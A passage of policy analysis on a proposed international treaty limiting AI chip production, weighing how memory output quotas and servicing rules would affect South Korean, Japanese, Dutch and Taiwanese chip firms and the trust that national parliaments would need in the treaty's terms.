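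Output quotas could turn some chip firms into supporters of a treaty. Quotas on high-bandwidth memory would let SK hynix and Samsung charge more for it, and the South Korean treasury would collect part of the gain as tax. Buyers would pay the higher prices, including any Korean companies building AI data centres. Japan would want a quota for Rapidus, which under a fixed total would have to come out of another firm's share, probably TSMC's. Raising the total would be an easy way to satisfy everyone, but a cap that rose with each new member would soon stop limiting output.

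The best combination for the Netherlands would probably be an agreement that includes China, limits trade to its parties and allows continued servicing. Japan could accept a modest quota with support for Rapidus. South Korea is a harder case, because any measure on the list that replaced the profits of the present boom would also leave AI chip production close to its current level.

A parliament would also have to trust that these terms would last. Washington and Beijing could amend the MIRI draft on their own, so a Dutch MP who voted for the treaty because it allowed servicing could see that permission removed a year later. That MP might reasonably ask for a rule requiring Dutch consent to any change in the servicing clause.
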